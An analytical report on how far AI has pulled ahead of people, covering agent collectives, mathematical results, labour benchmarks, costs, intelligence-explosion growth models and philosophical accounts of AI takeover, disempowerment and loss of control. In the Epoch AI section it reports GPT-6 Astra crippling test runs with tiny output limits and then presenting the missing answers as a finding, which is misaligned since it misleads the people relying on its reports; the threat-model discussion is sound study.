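Computers differ most from people in how quickly their numbers can grow. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and training the next one takes just as long. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy of an AI can include its memories as well as its skills. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would be enough to run ten billion copies for every one today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The calculation is hypothetical,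 because spending may slow and better models may need more computing power per copy.

Quality is the hardest to define. If one mind is better than another because it knows what to ignore, no realistic amount of extra speed will make up the difference. One can object that quality is only a matter of speed, since a patient beginner could in principle play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation. But there are vastly more possible games than atoms in the observable universe, so the beginner would never finish. A grandmaster plays well by not considering most of them.

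Extra minds don't always make up for it either. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a group as collectively intelligent only if it does better on a task than its best member does alone, which is a stricter standard than beating its average member.

Researchers tested Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. Test agents disguised as ordinary members posted 2,158 very hard exam questions. Two of the models that commonly power Moltbook's agents answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions correctly on their own. The discussion threads reached the right answer on only three questions (0.14%), mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments. On the 35 questions that did get comments, the threads reached three right answers, while the two models answered five and seven correctly, a difference too small to show much.

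In an easier and more informative experiment, Li and colleagues scattered the facts needed to solve simple arithmetic problems across comments by different agents. Other agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts, but 11 of the 12 attempts at an answer were correct. The agents could combine what others had written, but usually did not. However, nobody had assigned them the work, and a company whose staff had no duties would probably do badly too. The study is good evidence that having many agents is not enough to make a group capable, but it is weak evidence about what a well-organised group could do.

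Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. A majority vote is then right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. Three copies with the same 70% accuracy that always err together are right only 70% of the time, and adding a million more wouldn't improve that. Voting lowers accuracy if each of the three people is right only 40% of the time, because the majority is then right 35.2% of the time.

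Votes matter less when answers are easy to check, because then a single success is enough. If each of 950 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁹⁵⁰, or about 99.99%. Mathematical proofs are like this, since a computer can check them. Searching a large database for odd patterns is also like this, to a lesser degree.

### What 950 agents add up to

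Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had carried out a search of this kind. The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the result as a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

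According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked in parallel for about 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidates and narrowed those to 20. One agent noticed a regularly repeating pattern in the DNA beside one of the enzymes. The function of this enzyme system was still unknown when Anthropic announced it. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

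The agents worked for at most 950 × 21 = 19,950 hours, or almost ten working years at 2,000 hours a year. But Anthropic estimates, in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If that means between four weeks (about 160 working hours) and three months (about 500), an hour of one agent's time replaced between 30 and 90 seconds of a scientist's.

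Idle time may explain part of the gap. The agents used about 210 million tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word. That is about 221,000 per agent, or three a second over 21 hours. Models can write much faster, so many of the agents were probably waiting for other software or ran for only part of the period.

The more general reason is that some work has to happen in order. A scientist spends the second year of a project on questions that the first year raised, and 950 agents who all start at once don't have those questions yet. Suppose a project takes one person 20,000 hours, of which 1,000 consist of steps that each depend on the one before. If 950 agents work at human speed and share the other 19,000 hours perfectly, the project takes 1,000 + 19,000 ÷ 950 = 1,020 hours. That is only about 20 times faster than one agent, and doubling the number of agents would save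 only ten more hours. Faster agents could also shorten the 1,000 hours, except for any spent waiting on experiments.

The search also shows that the test for collective intelligence needs a deadline. A single agent working through the same material without a break would have needed more than two years, so the group easily beat its best member at finding the pattern by the next day. With no deadline, one agent might have found the same pattern.

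How much people guided the search is in dispute. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues conclude in the company's technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that language models can "autonomously detect anomalies" and start biological discoveries. But the scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not publish the exact prompts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Czech site Smartmania reports in *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* that the instructions directed the agents to unknown partner genes right beside the enzyme but did not mention repeats. A supervising agent then sent another agent to inspect the nearby DNA, which noticed the repeats in the raw sequence.

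Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, stresses the expertise behind the instructions. Scripps News quotes him as saying that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit because they had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same systems for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. He had shared unpublished drafts with Claude. Anthropic told reporters that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. Mestre does not accuse the company of taking his work. He thinks it more likely that people directed the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer quoted in The New York Times, said that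 he and his colleagues had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years and that many of them knew about the systems.

Whether Mestre found the system first matters more here than how the prompts were worded. If a small human team had already found it, even a fully autonomous search would be evidence that AI can work fast and in large numbers, but not that it can notice things a good specialist would miss. The search also took only ten agent-years. Even if an agent's hour counts as equal to a scientist's, that is a ten-thousandth of the 100,000 expert-years that superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would have to beat.

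### Firms and states

If superintelligence only meant outperforming every individual, some organizations would already qualify. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner, which none of its employees could do alone. A tax authority assesses more returns in a week than its best inspector could in a lifetime. Bostrom counts firms and countries as collective intelligences, but not as superintelligent ones, because a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. Genewein and colleagues also exclude them, because a system must outperform something like a large corporation to count as superintelligent.

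A better reason than definition for excluding organisations is that they do well when they can divide a job into parts, but much less well when someone has to have a single very good idea. A firm can hire a person with exceptional ability, but it can't create that ability by adding staff. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

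A collective of AI agents could escape some of these limits. A firm cannot duplicate its best engineer or make its staff think ten times faster, and its employees share what they learn only through documents and meetings, which lose much of it. Identical AI copies could share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that each copy's experience makes to its weights. Moltbook shows that agents can have fast connections and still ignore one another, so developers would have to organise such a collective well to get the benefit.

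Firms and states also consist of people, which limits what they can do with their superior abilities. Employees can refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper, and a government can do very little if its clerks and soldiers stay at home. A collective of AI agents would not need human cooperation for work it could do itself.

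## What "ahead" means, and where AI stands in December 2026

Whichever group AI is compared with, "ahead" can mean four things. Suppose a translation agency compares an AI with its staff. The AI might translate contracts better than any of them. It might outperform them on many kinds of text, from contracts to film subtitles. It might translate a contract equally well for a tenth of the price. Or it might be worse at everything today but improving so fast that the staff expect it to overtake them within a year. As of December 2026, the evidence that AI is ahead is strong in some of these senses and weak in others.

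### The best single results

Every expert who has tried to solve an open problem in mathematics has failed, so a solution by AI is good evidence that AI can outperform the best people at something. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

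On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a single model. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, so the model made progress on perhaps one problem in eleven. Its successes included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking.

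One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems so hard that people settle for approximate answers. An example is splitting a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless fast methods also exist for a huge class of problems that nearly all experts think have none.

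The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations of Lean experts certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician, Levent Alpöge, steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of the subject. The proof is therefore joint work, although Claude did the part that Alpöge could not have done.

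A human may also have solved the problem first. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If the proof holds up, AI will only have equalled the best human on this problem. But nobody working without AI has come close to matching the rest of AI's output this year, which Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) puts at hundreds of long-standing problems solved since September.

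### How much work AI can do

To test whether AI is better across many tasks, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished jobs from freelancers for *Remote Labor Index*. Alexandr Wang, whose post on superintelligence gave such importance to the Riemann proof, is one of the paper's senior authors. The 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

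Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and the work that the professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. A human evaluator then compares its work with the professional's and gives one of three marks:

1. The AI's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
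3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

The score, which Mazeika and colleagues call the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. Evaluators judge the work as a whole because a design can satisfy every item on a checklist and still look amateurish. They agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, or about 99 projects. The previous version had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Fable 5.2's score is more than 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier, but a client who gave it all 240 projects would still have reason to reject almost six in ten.

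The comparison is strict in one way, because the AI's work on each project is compared with that of a professional who had already completed it successfully. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail some of the projects too. The comparison is lenient in other ways, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. Most jobs include some of this work.

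Scores of this kind can also jump when the AI has improved only modestly. Suppose a client accepts a job only if it meets 20 requirements, and an AI meets each one 90% of the time, independently. It then completes 0.9²⁰ = 12% of jobs. If it improves to 95% on each requirement, it completes 0.95²⁰ = 36%. The share of completed jobs triples, although the AI is only slightly more reliable on each requirement. The jump from 17.9% to 41.3% therefore does not mean that Fable 5.2 is more than twice as capable as its predecessor.

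The same arithmetic explains why a model can do most of a job and still fail it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated multi-week office projects, each with its information scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several documents. On a later version of the test, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the individual criteria.

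Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks the group does regularly and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements, which Hong and colleagues count as failure because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Epoch AI did automate one task, making basic charts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard.

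AI no longer fails at tasks just because they are long. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-run translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In that translation, the old program showed at every point what the new one should do. AI did worse on Epoch AI's tasks, which took less time, because nobody had written down what a good research plan or a clear graphic looks like.

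Little of this evidence concerns physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robotics benchmark, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but the robots and everything they handled were simulated. A simulator leaves out much of what makes a plumber's work difficult, such as corroded pipes and cupboards that nobody has measured. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, considers only whether the model is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Its answer is "almost", because within many tasks the model still falls well behind people on some important part.

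### Cheaper for the same result

AI's costs are easier to track than its abilities, because cost has a standard unit. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

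The figure of 13 averages quite different rates. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics contest to 1,000-fold elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues try to separate the cost of computing from what companies charge for it, and think that the computing cost of a fixed job falls at least 4-fold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $15,000 worth in eight years.

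These studies compare AI with earlier AI. A customer comparing the cost of AI with that of a person also has to count the cost of checking and of failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, the median in the Remote Labor Index, while an AI attempt costs $30 and checking it costs $50. If the AI succeeds 41.3% of the time and the customer hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is 30 + 50 + 0.587 × 200 = $197.40, less than $3 below the freelancer's fee. A 13-fold fall in the price of the attempt would save another $28, while raising the success rate to 80% at the original price would save another $77. On work that AI often gets wrong, better models therefore reduce the customer's costs more than cheaper ones do. On exam questions that AI nearly always gets right, it is already far cheaper than hiring a person who could answer them.

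### Improving faster

AI is improving much faster than people are. Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI agents became 16 times as likely to satisfy clients on the Remote Labor Index, and no human profession improved that much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It found that this length doubles about every three months, with or without models that are expensive to run, though the doubling time differs slightly. It warns that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make long tasks look more affordable than they are.

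A faster rate of improvement puts AI ahead only if it lasts, which depends on its cause. Much of the recent progress comes from people buying more chips and hiring more researchers, whose numbers cannot keep multiplying forever. But chips explain only part of this progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If AI starts making the improvements itself, progress could continue, or even accelerate, without a matching increase in human effort.

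### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good sketched this possibility in a few sentences in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers gave it a more careful form in a 2010 paper on the singularity, a common name for the explosion's outcome. He wanted to know whether AI would go as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Their reasoning comes to something like this:

1. People will build an AI that is at least as good at designing AI as the best human researchers.
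2. That AI will be able to design a better designer than itself.
3. Each gain in ability will bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to make further gains.
4. Nothing will stop the process before AI is far ahead of people.

The results of 2026 make it much more plausible that AI will match the best AI researchers, but they don't settle the matter. Understanding AI observes that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical work of improving models, but that such skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. One of OpenAI's October results is an example of a mathematical advance that may not make models faster. Models spend most of their computing time multiplying large grids of numbers, and OpenAI's model found a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.25 for grids with n rows and n columns, compared with n³ for the method taught in schools. For n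 = 1,000, the formulas give about 6 million steps instead of a billion. But the new formula leaves out a fixed multiplier that can be enormous, and Zvi quotes a summary saying that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

AI research also involves choosing which experiments to run and noticing when one has gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra's mistake at Epoch AI was a failure at this. But a supervisor can point out such mistakes and a developer can train against them, so this one is weak evidence that AI will never do the job.

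Chalmers supports the step from equal to better designers by appealing to extendible methods, which people can push further to get better results. Training is extendible, since more computing power and better data have so far produced better models. Ordinary human reproduction isn't, because two clever parents cannot have a cleverer child by trying harder. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, whether or not a human ever wrote them down, and the October model had no existing proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to imitate. This weakens the objection that a model that learns from human writing should level off at about the human level, which was a reasonable worry when models did little but imitate text.

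The claim about proportionate gains is the most doubtful. In a 2024 paper against the singularity hypothesis, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Computer chips are his best example. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, a system that is twice as good at research might need much more than twice the effort to find its next improvement.

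People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all of this. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers, and AI that does AI research would in effect add researchers each time it improved. Growth would speed up if research effort grew faster than the problems got harder, a condition that a simple model makes precise.

### A model of growth

Let A be the amount of research work that AI software can get out of a fixed stock of chips. This gives ability a unit, which "intelligence" lacks. Suppose that A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power p:

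dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant that sets the initial speed. With p = 1, A doubles at regular intervals. For other values of p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
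| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Total time to reach 16 times the start | 87 months | 48 months | 31 months |
| Total time to reach 1,024 times the start | 75 years | 10 years | 40 months |

With p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. This is hyperbolic growth. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but it could describe the process quite well until something slows the growth. The total time is proportional to the first doubling time, so if the first doubling took three months, the total would be about ten months.

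The value of p depends on the two opposing effects in the dispute. Suppose that doubling the research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^a, and that each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^b because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the effort, and p = 1 + a − b. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, p is 1.5. With the two numbers swapped, it is 0.5. Thorstad's objection is in effect that b is large. His opponents can accept this and still argue that p is above 1, as long as a is larger than b.

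### What is known about p

Nobody has measured p, because AI does not yet do all of the research, but past progress roughly indicates whether it is above or below 1. If software and human research effort each grew at a steady percentage rate, the two forces must have been in balance. In that case, a ÷ b equals the logarithm of software's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's, and p is above 1 if that ratio is above 1.

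The yearly growth factors from Genewein and colleagues are 3 for the efficiency of algorithms and 2.5 for spending on hardware. If research effort grew as fast as that spending, a ÷ b = ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.2, and progress would accelerate. But researchers learn a lot from large training runs, and the computing used in the largest ones has grown 4-fold a year. If effort grew at that rate, a ÷ b = ln 3 ÷ ln 4 = 0.79, and progress would slow down. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 6-fold a year, raises the second ratio to 1.3. Reasonable readings of the same data therefore fall on both sides of the line, and these figures don't justify confidence about which side p is on.

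The historical figures probably also make an explosion look more likely than it is, because human researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. During a very fast explosion, the stock of chips would hardly grow, since factories take years to build, so extra research effort would produce less progress than it used to. If experiments take up half the time in AI research and cannot go any faster, even infinitely quick thinkers would only double the pace.

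*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that progress will be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics, and expects it to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science. AI research is somewhere in between. Its experiments run on computers, so more efficient software reduces the computing power each one needs, and good researchers can often learn what they need from a small model instead of a large one. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can find this out only by running a large experiment.

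The value of p may change over time. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because growth in finite systems normally follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before it becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows when the slowdown would begin. The effect of the explosion depends on that timing. If p starts at 1.5 but growth stops at four times the initial level, the explosion ends in less than two years and results in a useful improvement in software. If growth stops at a thousand times the initial level, the slowdown comes too late to make much difference to anyone living through it.

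People could also stop the process themselves. Chalmers said his conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", which include disasters and a decision not to continue. Wang, in complaining about a "handover", assumes that people can still decide to stop.

### Far ahead without an explosion

AI could pull far ahead even if p is below 1. With p = 0.5 and a first doubling in 12 months, A grows 26-fold in ten years. The number of chips is fixed in this model, so adding more would increase the growth.

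*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument that does not depend on p. It estimates that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. If the human total grows by 4% a year, then at 500 times that rate the AI total grows by 2,000% a year, or 21-fold. Starting from 1% of the human total, the AI total would overtake it in about 18 months. The paper predicts that this growth will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

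The weak point is the assumption that human and AI work are equivalent and can be added together. Anthropic's 950 agents, for example, spent almost ten working years on what might take a scientist weeks or months. If an hour of AI time is worth a hundredth of an expert's, the crossing comes only 18 months later at 21-fold annual growth. A harder problem is work that AI cannot do at all, because more AI time adds nothing to it. The unfinished parts of Epoch AI's tasks and most physical work could therefore hold back the total for a long time, however much mathematics AI produces.

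The value of p matters most for how long people would have to react. A thousandfold gain that takes 75 years gives several generations of lawmakers time to notice mistakes and correct them. If the same gain takes 40 months, with five of the ten doublings in the last six months, many lawmakers would still be in the term they were serving when it began.

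## What influence is, and how it differs from ability

An AI may do a thousand times as much research as it did a few years earlier and still have no say in how anyone uses the results. Having a say is a form of influence, a word people use in several senses.

### Effect, capacity, power and authority

A thing has a causal effect on an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. By that standard, the weather has more influence than most governments. Bees and wheat also have a large effect on human life. Many orchards would bear little fruit without bees, and millions of farmers plan their working year around the wheat harvest, but neither bees nor wheat aim at any of this. The fact that AI is changing how people work, shop or vote is therefore weak evidence about who is in charge.

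Power to get what one wants is different, because only something with aims can have it. The philosopher Adam Bales calls it "power-to" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Money is a typical source, since it helps with almost any aim. Ability contributes to power-to without guaranteeing it. A brilliant engineer in a prison cell has very little, and Stockfish can do nothing except play chess.

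Power over other people is the capacity to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, a definition Bales takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Muggers and tax inspectors both have this power.

Authority is power over people that those people accept. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and it helps their careers, so it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them.

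A job title is a poor guide to who has authority in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager with too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, may approve whatever the staff suggest.

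If AI gains power, it doesn't follow that people will lose it. Bales points out that the argument that they will, which assumes one party's gain in power is always another's loss, switches between meanings of "power". The usual reasons for expecting AI to gain power concern power-to, which one party can gain without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more than before, and so can the patients. AI might still take power from people, for example by buying up land they need, but showing that it would requires a further argument.

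To eclipse people in influence, AI needs more than a causal effect on outcomes, but it doesn't need authority. The outcome has to depend on what the AI selects, so that a different selection would have led to a different outcome and no person would have overruled it. Wheat doesn't meet this standard because it selects nothing, and Facebook's feed doesn't because people can overrule it.

### Three ways of losing power

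Bales asks what people would lose if AI systems acquired a lot of power for themselves. He distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement, each of which can occur without the others.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. Suppose an AI grows rich and hires thousands of people to do work that serves its own aims. Whether it dominates them depends on what makes power illegitimate. On one view, power over someone is legitimate only if the holder uses it for that person's benefit, so the AI dominates its staff however well it pays. On a looser view, the power is legitimate if the staff in fact benefit. Bales favours the stricter view, though he allows that the benefits could outweigh the harm. One problem with the stricter view is that most human employers also hire people for their own ends, so it implies that they already dominate their staff.

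Some political philosophers count even unused power as domination, because a person who depends on a master's good mood is not free. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea, known as republican liberty, to advertising and social media algorithms. These algorithms can shape what people think without their noticing, and users have little power over them. On this account, domination through AI already exists without any takeover, although the power arguably belongs to the companies that run the algorithms. Bales focuses on power that AI exercises, but he thinks very powerful AI would plausibly have unused power too.

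Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friendships and a sense of purpose. An AI could cause it without giving anyone an order. For example, an AI whose goal was to keep gaining computing power might take so much land and electricity that people could no longer farm or heat their homes. Bales thinks the danger depends heavily on how far a system's goals extend. A program that has to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, can always use more resources, while one that has a minute to say whether to buy a certain share needs few. He leaves open whether future systems will have such unlimited goals.

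Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its say over how civilisation develops. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody on Earth goes hungry or takes orders from an AI, but people have no say in how civilisation develops beyond Earth, which is nearly all of it. Because the definition concerns the whole species, humanity would not be disenfranchised under a human dictator, even if the dictator's subjects had no say, since a human would still be deciding.

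Several of these outcomes fall well short of catastrophe. Working for an AI could widen a person's options. To protect itself from people, an AI might only need to deny them a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether the galactic case counts as disempowerment at all.

The radical outcomes need stronger assumptions. The case for domination by force is most plausible if AI is capable enough to overpower people but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance, and if force works better for it than trade. Bales is not sure that any system would ever fall within that range of capability. Incapacitation doesn't require an AI within that range, because an AI could take what people need even if it had no use for them and no reason to fear them.

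Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One of its premises is that AI will disempower humanity, and another is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts that AI will disempower people in some sense can use Bales's distinctions to ask whether that kind of disempowerment would be catastrophic. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, instead distinguish between people who only lose their share of economic influence and people who can no longer meet their basic needs.

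### Control over AI and control over outcomes

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to keep, whereas Bales starts from what AI might gain. They observe that writers on "loss of control" usually mean that nobody can constrain an AI system, but that people ultimately care about a reliable food supply, friendships, or decent products and services. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people who want the sun to rise tomorrow don't control the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner isn't in control either, because luck is not reliable.

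Chin and colleagues set four conditions for being in control:

1. One must be able to set goals and to change them later.
2. One needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it.
3. One needs enough capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings produce. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this requisite variety.
4. The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

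An office manager wants to keep a building within two degrees of 20°C. She must be able to pick a different temperature if people complain. The thermostat has to measure the room's temperature and switch on the heater, and the heater has to be powerful enough for a blizzard. The plan also fails if the cleaners, who have goals of their own, leave the windows open all night.

People can lose control over outcomes while keeping full control over the AI. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added afterwards without further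 approval. Anyone could have closed the program at any time, but the company still lost control of its advertising, and its chief executive lost his job. Courts face a similar problem with fake evidence, which AI makes easy to produce but which is still hard to check, so judges lose some control over the courts even though the AI gains none.

The opposite case, in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without direct control over AI systems, is harder, though Chin and colleagues hope it is possible. Suppose AI systems run the whole food supply, nobody can correct or stop them, and everyone eats well. By the first of the four conditions, people control their food only if they can change the goal. Now suppose they decide to give up meat. If the AI systems go along with this, people can redirect them after all, which is a form of control over AI. If the systems carry on as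 before, people don't control their food, even though the supply is good and reliable.

People can get around this by relying on something else. A small country can run its own schools without controlling its neighbours. Likewise, people could stay in control of their food by keeping farms that no AI runs, even while AI systems they could not control operated elsewhere. This works only while people can deal with the trouble those systems cause. Chin and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which AI produces more disruption than any human system can handle. If disruption took up 1% of people's capacity to respond today and doubled every year while that capacity stayed the same, the disruption would exceed it in less than seven years.

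People can control an outcome without controlling the details, though this can look like having no control. A delivery company doesn't steer its trucks, but it can dismiss a driver. Similarly, people may not need to follow every step an AI takes if they can still stop or redirect it. If they give up that ability, they keep control over outcomes only where AI is too weak to interfere or happens to leave them alone.

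Another weakness of the definition is that it counts only attainable goals, so a person whose options shrink can remain in control by wanting less. A prisoner who wants only what the prison provides gets everything he wants. Chin and colleagues do count it as a partial loss of control when someone can no longer set goals in some area of life, but applying this requires a list of areas that doesn't shrink with the person's expectations. AI can also change what people want, as the experiment with X's ranked feed suggests.

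### Four combinations of ability and influence

In the table below, a system has high ability if it does its job better than a competent person would, and high influence if a lot depends on its output and people rarely overrule it.

| | Little influence | Much influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Little ability** | Air Canada's chatbot | The Dutch system for flagging benefit fraud |
| **Much ability** | Stockfish | An imagined AI that runs a country's air defences |

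In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to pick out "high-risk" benefit applicants and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Both systems did their jobs badly, but the Dutch system had more influence because officials treated its output as grounds for action against whole families, while the chatbot's mistake concerned one discount. This difference came from the consequences people had attached to each system's output, and better performance would not have changed it.

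The last cell holds an imagined case because the most capable current models still mostly work on tasks that people assign to them and can take away. A grand title alone would not qualify a system for that cell. Albania appointed an AI chatbot called Diella as a minister in 2025, and Chin and colleagues remark that it took over decisions "at least on paper". The appointment shows what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. Diella has real authority only if the ministry's decisions change when the chatbot's output does, which would have to be checked.

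### Tests for eclipse in influence

"Eclipse" has no agreed technical definition, and the four tests below are specific to this report. They apply to one area of decisions at a time, such as a company's investments or a country's defence.

1. **Goals.** Who sets them?
2. **Refusal.** Whose refusal stops a decision?
3. **Reversal.** Who could undo the arrangement, and how quickly?
4. **Permanence.** Will people ever get their influence back?

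The tests run roughly from mild to severe. If people set the goals and an AI picks the means, people have only delegated some work. If the AI also sets the goals, people no longer direct the work, though they can still say no. If saying no doesn't stop the AI, the AI decides what happens. If, in addition, nobody could undo the arrangement in time to matter, AI has eclipsed people in that area. To eclipse humanity in influence, AI would have to do this in most of the areas people care about.

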